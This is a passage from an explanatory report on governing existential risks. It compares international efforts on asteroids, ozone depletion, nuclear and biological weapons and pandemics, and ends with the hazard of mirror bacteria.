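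| Responsibility shared between governments | Unclear roles | European migrant crisis, 2015–16 |
| Technological origins | Rules that lag behind technology | Bird flu experiments, 2011 |
| Novelty | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl, 1986 |

The hope is that institutions designed around these features could also cope with a hazard nobody has predicted. The list is too loose to support much more than that. The report acknowledges that some hazards do not have technological origins. Volcanoes are one example, and their eruptions do not grow exponentially either. The selection method, which left asteroid impacts out of the top ten, is also crude because it measures agreement and a hazard needed only five responses to qualify.

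A shared physical pathway is better evidence for governing risks together. Gases from a very large eruption form droplets in the upper atmosphere that reflect sunlight. Soot from cities burning after a nuclear war or dust from an asteroid impact would also block sunlight. In each case the Earth cools and harvests fail. According to estimates that Stauffer and colleagues cite, a large eruption could reduce the food supply by the amount that feeds 1 to 2.9 billion people, and a nuclear winter could starve as many as 5 billion. A plan for growing food with little sunlight would help after any of these disasters.

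Comparisons between hazards are only useful if the figures measure the same thing. Sundaram and Mani contrast a one in six chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century with Ord's figure of one in 10,000, and report the view that such differences lead people to neglect volcanoes. But the higher figure is the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more, while Ord estimated the chance that an eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. The magnitude 7 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815 caused famine on several continents but did not threaten humanity's survival. A common assessor would have to make such estimates comparable before ranking the hazards.

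### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

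If the three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 5%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves that risk, but a cut of two percentage points reduces it most where the probability is already lowest. Going from 20% to 18% in the first layer reduces the risk of extinction by 10%, while going from 5% to 3% in the last layer reduces it by 40%.

The formula also shows why separate agencies could neglect resilience. Suppose the next century has a 3% chance of a nuclear war, a 1% chance of a volcanic eruption and a 0.01% chance of an asteroid impact large enough to block sunlight. Suppose too that each of these disasters would have a 10% chance of causing extinction through famine, and that better food planning would halve that chance.

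| Agency responsible for | Chance of the disaster | Reduction in extinction risk from food planning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 3% | 0.15 percentage points |
| Eruptions | 1% | 0.05 percentage points |
| Asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0005 percentage points |
| All three | About 4% | About 0.2 percentage points |

Each agency would consider only the benefits in its own area, so each might reject a plan that was worthwhile overall. States face the same problem when they pay for global safety, but here it arises between departments of one government.

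Some hazards share fewer layers of defence with other risks. If a physics experiment destroyed the Earth, neither response nor resilience would help. An intelligent enemy is harder to defend against than a volcano because it could attack hospitals and food stores as well as cause the original disaster.

### Vulnerabilities as well as hazards

Resilience depends on the weaknesses in society as well as on emergency plans. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, for example. Weak buildings make a city vulnerable to it, and a position near a fault exposes the city to it. They sort vulnerabilities by how these come about:

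| Type | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The conditions of human existence | The need for a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | No working defence against asteroids |
| Active | Careless or badly designed action | Farmers worldwide relying on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Nuclear missiles that are ready to launch on a warning |

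Governments can do little about ontological vulnerabilities. The other three types roughly match the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention, which helps to identify who ought to act. Liu and colleagues fear that a simple technical fix for one hazard could give politicians an excuse to do nothing more, leaving society as fragile as before.

They also warn that reducing one risk can make another worse. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic virus, but it could also strengthen a totalitarian government, or weaken deterrence by revealing where nuclear forces are hidden. A health agency could approve the surveillance without noticing either danger, whereas a body that assesses all existential risks would be expected to look for both.

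Nobody knows how to measure the equation's three factors on a common scale, so it is best read as a reminder to consider all of them. It also sets no clear limit on what to include. Liu and colleagues count urbanisation, inequality and cultural uniformity among the things that leave humanity exposed or vulnerable. An institution responsible for every such weakness could claim authority over most of public policy. The equation therefore supports studying vulnerabilities together, but it does little to justify putting one organisation in charge of them.

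Preparing for unknown hazards raises fewer problems of this kind. Disease surveillance might detect illness from a new danger before anyone had identified the cause. Rhodes and Kemp think that strengthening general preparation and recovery should take priority over trying to identify unknown hazards in advance, because it would help with known ones too.

### Why projects cannot be judged one by one

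Even an assessor with perfect information about each hazard could make mistakes by considering the hazards separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) proved in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even when the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

In their model, w is the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe, if it were the only one they could avert, and τ is the share that averting it would actually cost. How quickly extra consumption loses its value depends on γ, the number that Jones used in his model of AI. When γ is above 1, the benefit and cost of each project are

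B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the 1 + Ks)

Because the costs of projects multiply while their benefits only add up, each project chosen makes the next harder to justify. A further project is worthwhile only if B > K × (1 + the sum of the Bs already chosen), where B is its benefit and K is its cost. Each project makes people poorer now, so the next sacrifice is more painful. It also makes the future richer on average, so protecting it further matters less.

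Suppose γ is 2 and there are five similar catastrophes. People would give up 20% of consumption to avert any one of them, and doing so costs 15%.

| Number averted | Most that people would pay | Total cost | Net effect, as a change in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | +6.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 28% | +8.4% |
| 3 | 43% | 39% | +7.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 48% | +4.4% |
| 5 | 55.56% | 55.63% | −0.2% |

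Five separate ministries would each approve their own project, but the five projects together would leave society slightly worse off than doing nothing. The best choice is to avert two of the five risks.

The costs in this example are enormous. *Avoiding armageddon*, City AM's newspaper account of the research, explains that the usual test works well for a few projects that are small compared with the economy. If each of the five projects were worth 0.2% of consumption and cost 0.15%, society should go ahead with all of them. The $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley considered would cost less than 0.2% of American output a year over a decade, so a government need not compare all possible projects before starting on measures of that size.

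The calculation above also assumes that society survives each catastrophe, only poorer. When hazards threaten extinction, removing one can make removing another more valuable. In the simple model Thorstad used, every century of human life is worth v. If two hazards each carry a 10% risk of extinction per century and all others add 1%, the future is worth about 4v. Permanently removing one of the two raises this to about 8v, and removing both raises it to 99v. Two agencies that each assessed only their own hazard would report a gain of about 4v apiece, although a joint programme would add 95v. Assessing hazards separately can therefore lead to approving too much prevention or far too little.

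### What international law already requires

A thin form of common law already exists. The rule against cross-border harm set out in the 1941 smelter case has become part of customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the duty also protects areas outside any state's control, such as the high seas.

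In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion. It held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. Due diligence means making a proper effort, even though that effort may not succeed. A state that fails to make it may have to stop the conduct and pay for the damage. The Court considered only greenhouse gases, but a lawyer could argue by analogy that a state must also supervise a laboratory that might start a pandemic.

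However, advisory opinions do not bind states, and compensation is no use after extinction. In 1996 the Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. That is when a nuclear war might be most likely. Rhodes and Kemp also doubt that customary law would stop a state from starting solar geoengineering.

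Human rights law offers another common basis for governing these risks, which the German lawyer Silja Voeneky explores in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). States already have a duty to protect the right to life, whether the threat is a virus or a bomb. The rights to privacy and free expression also limit what governments may do in the name of safety. The main weakness is that human rights belong to individuals, and courts usually hear claims from people who are already alive against the state that has power over them. A person not yet born could not sue, and someone in Kenya would struggle to sue over an experiment in California.

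### Proposals for a treaty and an emergency platform

Some lawyers want states to agree on more specific duties. *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) proposed an international regime for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, because these technologies did not fit neatly into existing agreements. This would unify governance only partly, by grouping hazards that raise similar problems of research and misuse and leaving volcanoes and asteroids to other arrangements.

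Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, proposed a broader treaty in The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*. A panel of experts or state representatives would decide by a qualified majority which risks were "urgent", meaning that the cost of reducing them was rising quickly or that they were about to become unmanageable. Each member would have to act against such risks on its territory and ask for help if it could not cope. If it refused, the others could take all necessary lawful action to compel it.

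States would probably resist giving a panel so much power. Kohler therefore also proposes adding a clause to ordinary agreements that would let states suspend their obligations to a country that failed to act. One major power could start spreading this clause without waiting for a global treaty. The clause would give the duty some force, but it would be dangerous in the wrong agreement. For instance, suspending a nuclear inspection treaty to punish a state for poor laboratory safety could increase one existential risk to reduce another.

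The UN has considered a more modest arrangement. In 2021 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an "emergency platform" that would bring together governments, UN agencies, banks and companies when a shock affected many countries and sectors at once. A 2023 policy brief suggested that he should have standing authority to convene it. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, states asked him only to prepare procedures for them to consider. They specified that any platform would be temporary rather than a standing institution.

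Such a platform could strengthen the response layer for many hazards, including unknown ones. But it would begin work only after a shock, so it cannot replace prevention, and it would help little in a catastrophe that left no time to meet.

### The case for many institutions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that global problems need a single global authority. She favoured polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies act at different levels and learn from one another. On climate change, she argued that cities, regions and groups of states could begin cutting emissions, build trust and test policies without waiting for a worldwide treaty. She acknowledged that local efforts may conflict or move pollution elsewhere.

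Ostrom's early research on American police forces suggests how to divide the work. She and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized forces generally served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. Civilisation can survive failures in policing, so her evidence only weakly supports experimenting with existential hazards. It is more relevant to deciding which tasks benefit from scale.

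Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this question for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body could have more political power, avoid duplicated work and make it easier for poor countries to take part. It would also prevent forum shopping, in which governments and companies take each issue to whichever forum suits them best. But central bodies can be slow to set up and slow to change. Their founders also have to choose between strict rules, which fewer states will accept, and weak rules that attract nearly everyone. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that much depends on the design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system. All these difficulties would probably be greater for a body that covered every existential hazard, because it would need expertise in fields from virology to orbital mechanics.

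A central body is also a single point of failure. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia filed a complaint against the United States and Ukraine in 2022, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. If Russia had been the one accused, it could have vetoed an investigation however strong the evidence was.

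Several institutions can back each other up only if each can do the whole job. If three independent warning networks each have a 70% chance of spotting a danger, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But if each network watches a different part of the process and all three must succeed, the chance is 34%. Many institutions may also depend on the same source of money. Rhodes and Kemp note that the asteroid networks involve many organisations but rely heavily on national efforts, such as those NASA funds, and could struggle if a major partner withdrew.

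The best arrangement therefore depends on the task. A common body helps with comparing hazards, checking for side effects and planning for a long loss of sunlight. Weapons inspections, disease control and asteroid tracking need specialists, who can work under shared legal duties without joining one organisation. However, these specialists and their ministries could ignore the common body. British climate policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to publish a response to an independent committee's yearly progress reports. A similar duty would require a ministry that had not prepared for an eruption to explain why in public, although it would not force the ministry to prepare.

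## How well have international efforts to prevent global catastrophe worked?

Governments have worked together against several global dangers for decades, and their record is evidence of whether early international action is possible. The table compares four cases, with biological weapons and pandemics in separate rows because different agreements cover them.

| Hazard | When states acted | Who takes part | Binding rules and checks | Result so far |
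|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Before any known mass deaths | Space agencies and observatories that volunteer | No binding rules | Nearly all the largest objects found; one successful deflection test |
| Ozone loss | After the first warnings, before most of the harm | Every UN member | Binding limits; national reports and measurements of the air | About 99% of the chemicals phased out; slow recovery |
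| Nuclear war | After two bombings | Almost every state, but four nuclear-armed states are outside the main treaty | Inspections against the spread of weapons; no limits on the largest arsenals since February 2026 | Nine nuclear-armed states; far fewer warheads than in 1986 |
| Biological weapons | After small-scale use | 189 states | A complete ban with no inspections | No widespread use, but one vast secret programme |
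| Pandemics | After COVID-19 | Most states, without the United States | A binding agreement that is not yet in force | None yet |

### Asteroids

No impact is known to have killed large numbers of people in recorded history, yet in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across within a decade. Astronomers reached that share around 2010 and have now found about 95%. None of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the search has lowered the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids. Bostrom used a figure in 2002 of about one impact by a body this size every 500,000 years, or a one in 5,000 chance per century. If only the undiscovered 5% could hit the Earth in that time, the chance falls to about one in 100,000, excluding comets.

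Astronomers know much less about smaller objects. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 m across by the end of 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. One of these could devastate a region, though not civilisation.

Astronomers and space agencies also needed a way to plan a response together. The Secure World Foundation (2010), an American research group, describes how experts advised a UN team on near-Earth objects, formed in 2001, to create a warning network. Johnson and Drolshagen's *IAWN/SMPAG Report* (2015) records that a UN working group recommended two new bodies in February 2013 and that the General Assembly endorsed them in December. That February, while UN delegates were meeting in Vienna, an asteroid about 20 m across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The explosion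 may have made approval easier, but the proposal predated it.

According to SpaceNews, the International Asteroid Warning Network finds and tracks dangerous objects and notifies the world, while the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works out how to deflect them. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs says any space agency able to contribute can join the planning group. Neither body can order a state to do anything.

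In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 m across that orbits a larger one. Astronomers measured the effect by timing the orbit before and after. The orbit originally took 11 hours 55 minutes, and NASA needed to shorten it by only 73 seconds to call the test a success, according to *DART's epic asteroid crash*, a report on Space.com. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) found that the orbit became 33 minutes shorter, give or take one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened it by about seven minutes. Recoil from rock thrown out of the crater supplied the rest.

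The impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 mm a second, or 85 km a year. At that rate, an asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth would need 75 years to drift clear. A well-timed push that also changes its orbit around the Sun might reduce this to about 25 years. Deflection therefore depends on finding the asteroid early enough for a small push to work.

The warning network issued its first threat warning in 2025, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). A telescope in Chile had found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m across, on 27 December 2024. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the chance of it hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed the network's 1% threshold for a warning in late January. The chance peaked at 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon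 after all* (2026), and was far below 1% by the end of February.

The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then drop to zero without any mistake by astronomers. Suppose early observations show that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, is equally likely to cross at any point, and that the Earth is somewhere on the line. The chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. The next improvement will probably shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance will fall to zero.

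The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon then rose too, reaching 4.3% before NASA ruled out a collision using observations that the James Webb Space Telescope made in February 2026. It should miss by 21,200 km.

The danger to the Earth disappeared within weeks, so governments never had to decide whether to launch a mission, who would command it or who would pay if it went wrong. No treaty settles these questions, and older treaties could hinder a mission. A nuclear explosion may be the only way to deflect a large asteroid found late, but states agreed in 1963 not to set off nuclear explosions in space and in 1967 not to station nuclear weapons there.

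### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause cancers and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. By the end of the 1970s the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had restricted CFC sprays, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone.

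In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this hole. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low readings, but its software had marked them as possible errors.

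Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before they knew what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were still flying through the hole that month, and the measurements that clearly linked it to chlorine came out later. Governments had an alarming discovery and a theory that might explain it, but no proof yet, so the case falls between early and reactive governance.

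The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, because it only halved the use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But members could tighten it easily. If they cannot reach consensus, they can strengthen limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their own deadline up to 1996.

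The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members later also covered many products containing the controlled chemicals, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, help with their costs from a fund that rich countries paid into. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. The threat to trade alone had not persuaded China and India, which stayed out in 1987, but both joined soon after members agreed to create the fund.

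Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports its own production of ozone-depleting gases. Self-reporting alone would be weak verification, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air, which makes violations hard for any country to hide for long. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although every member was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

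Parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally set out to eliminate. In 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported that the September ozone hole over Antarctica had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for a century. Although governments responded within about two years of the hole's discovery, the damage will have lasted some eighty years.

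### Nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material, in return for access to civil nuclear technology.

The second half of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, has largely been kept. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today: the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined. The treaty does not fully explain the limited spread, since American promises of protection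 also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and that failure led the IAEA to seek wider powers.

Progress on disarmament has been much less steady. These are approximate numbers of warheads in the two largest military stockpiles.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
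| 1962 | 26,000 | 3,000 |
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The combined American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear stockpile rose for 16 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, then fell by almost 90%. Treaties in 1987 and 1991 required part of the cuts, but the end of the Cold War made the cuts possible. In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. Arms control seems to have worked best when the two governments already wanted fewer weapons.

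The last treaty limiting the U.S. and Russian arsenals was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that it limited each side to 1,550 warheads ready for use, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and in 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement to keep to the limits.

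The United States objected partly because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's short-range weapons. Russia replied that a wider agreement should also cover Britain and France, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Both demands are reasonable on their own, but each adds a condition that other countries must accept. China has refused to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. Daily Sabah's figure of over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia is higher than the one in the table because it includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

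On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. It may lead to talks, but for now it does not replace the limits or the inspections.

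Losing New START's inspections and data could matter as much as losing its limits. Under the treaty, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and received regular data on the other's forces. A government without such data has to plan for what its rival might have. Four decades of cuts have removed most of the warheads, but the two countries still each have about 1,700 long-range warheads ready for use. The total of 3,400 is not far below the 4,000 in the climate model that predicted years without harvests, so that catastrophe remains possible.

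### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It has 189 members, according to its small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026). Members may not develop, make, stockpile or transfer biological weapons, but no inspectors check whether they comply.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then broke it almost at once and kept breaking it for some two decades. Its secret biological weapons programme, the largest known in history, employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

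Inspecting for biological weapons would be harder than inspecting for nuclear weapons. A factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a state could destroy an illegal stock in hours and regrow it later from a few vials. Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. CBW Events (2026), a project that reports on the talks, calls verification perhaps the most contentious subject in the convention over the past 25 years.

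Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to add a fourth person to its three-person support unit. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory booklet with figures from 2024, puts the annual budget at just over $2.1 million. The OPCW (2024), which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, had a draft budget of €87.6 million for 2025, more than 40 times as much. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. But Syria had used chemical weapons after joining, so even inspectors cannot stop a determined government.

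CBW Events also notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and partly credits the convention. The taboo it expresses probably deters some governments. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because the armed forces had little use for them. The Soviet case also shows that outsiders can miss even a huge programme, so the absence of known stockpiles is much weaker evidence of success than the absence of nuclear tests would be.

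Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are trying to strengthen it through a working group, which is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The group has discussed seven subjects, including verification and scientific advances. After its August 2026 session it had only five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The UN's disarmament office lists these as 7–11 December (UNODA, 2026). CBW Events reports that, by the secretariat's count, 93.5% of the draft was highlighted in green or yellow, the colours used for less disputed passages. But states still disagreed about controls on exports of biological technology. On verification, they had agreed only that the 2027 conference should set up another working group, so success in December would lead to more talks rather than to inspections.

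### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. In response, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. This legally binding text commits them to prevent and prepare for outbreaks, and to share vaccines and medicines more fairly.

States left the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to an annex. Countries that find a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. During an emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their production, at least half of it donated. Many African and Asian governments insist that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits must carry equal weight, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire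 Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Algeria, speaking for the African group, has proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and that manufacturers sign contracts to use them.

Negotiators of the pathogen-sharing annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. States cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, so it has none of the 60 ratifications it needs to enter into force. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, lists further negotiating rounds from January to March. It also reports that the United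 States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

Even if it were in force, the agreement would do more for response than for prevention. It doesn't provide for laboratory inspections or give WHO the power to order lockdowns or vaccination. During the delay, older rules on reporting outbreaks still apply, and governments strengthened them in 2024.

### Why some efforts did better than others

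These cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause, but they do count against some simple explanations, such as the idea that visible evidence is enough to make governments act. Satellite maps of the ozone hole were easy to understand, and astronomers could follow 2024 YR4 night by night, but Hiroshima and COVID-19 were far more visible and neither led governments to remove the danger. Evidence may help most when it also points to a remedy. Scientists studying the ozone hole arrived at a short list of chemicals, while governments could not work out from the COVID-19 death toll how to divide the next vaccine.

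Low cost also helped. DART cost about $325 million, less than many satellites, and one space agency could do the work without waiting for others. Chemical companies found affordable substitutes for CFCs. But governments still haven't hired a few dozen inspectors for biological weapons, although this would also cost very little compared with military budgets.

A ban is easier to check when there are few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and from 1988 it supported a complete phase-out. Enriching uranium takes large plants, which has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Biological work needs only ordinary equipment that thousands of laboratories have. Even when producers are few, however, they may not want a ban. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

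Military value explains the differences between these cases better than any of these factors. CFCs had little military value, and states have little to hide from an asteroid survey. But governments that believe nuclear weapons guarantee their survival accept limits only while their rivals do, and they guard military secrets from inspectors. Military value also helps explain the odd history of biological weapons, since the United States thought they were of little use while the Soviet Union expected an advantage from breaking the ban.

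The Pandemic Agreement does not fit this pattern, because its annex has stalled over money and medicine rather than weapons. The ozone negotiators faced a similar quarrel between rich and poor countries and settled it with a fund. The annex asks governments to give away a fifth of a scarce vaccine while voters at home are dying, which is much harder than paying into a fund in ordinary years. Governments may find it easier to pay in advance, for example by building vaccine factories in poorer regions.

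### What the record cannot test

Only survivors can study how well prevention works, so the record could never include a failure that ended in extinction. This survivorship bias is smaller for failures that people can survive. A nuclear war that killed ten million people would appear in the record, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is some evidence that restraint has worked.

None of these efforts has faced an event that could have caused extinction. The asteroid 2024 YR4 might have destroyed a city. An asteroid 10 km across would have about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so DART's impact would have changed its speed by about 1/300,000 as much as it changed Dimorphos's. COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years, and Bostrom lists thinning of the ozone layer among the harms that humanity can endure.

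Luck also contributed to the success with ozone. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if manufacturers had based their products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought a catastrophic hole could have opened over the whole world, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

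## Are artificial intelligence and mirror bacteria being governed before disaster?

Governments limited CFCs only after the ozone hole had opened. They can still regulate mirror bacteria before any harm occurs, because nobody has made them yet. Companies already sell advanced AI worldwide, and it has caused accidents, though none came close to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts both biotechnology and machine intelligence among the leading sources of existential risk, so the two cases test whether governments will act on warnings before a disaster happens.

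### The hazard of mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life nearly always uses only one form of each. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the amino acids in proteins are almost exclusively left-handed, and sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In theory it would work like an ordinary bacterium, because its reflected parts would still fit one another. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, since it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, so only people could create this risk.

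Immune systems and the viruses that keep bacteria in check both recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Because a mirror bacterium's molecules would be reversed, it might escape both. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. Most existing antibiotics would probably fail too. WHO thinks it should be possible to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but probably not to protect every affected species.

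Scientists set out this danger in the journal *Science* in December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, and several had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), a press release from an American genetics institute. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

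Some specialists think the warning goes too far. AAI (2025), from the American Association of Immunologists, reports one critic's objection that the warning included too little about how immune systems might respond and about the many drugs already available. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert meeting, adds that the mismatch hiding a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from causing disease, and that nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

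Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis and agreed with its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but finds the evidence on immune evasion less certain.

The experts at the British meeting thought that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life was created. Governments would then have to choose between remaining ignorant of those risks and allowing an experiment that might be irreversible. But Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that researchers could study how immune systems react without taking any step towards creating a living mirror organism. If he is right, delay has option value because scientists can learn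 in the meantime.

### From a warning to a funding ban

Scientists warned about mirror organisms three decades before the 2024 warning. Ireland notes that they wrote in *Science* in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and that anyone hoping to make them should first consider the matter in detail. The 1992 warning had little visible effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

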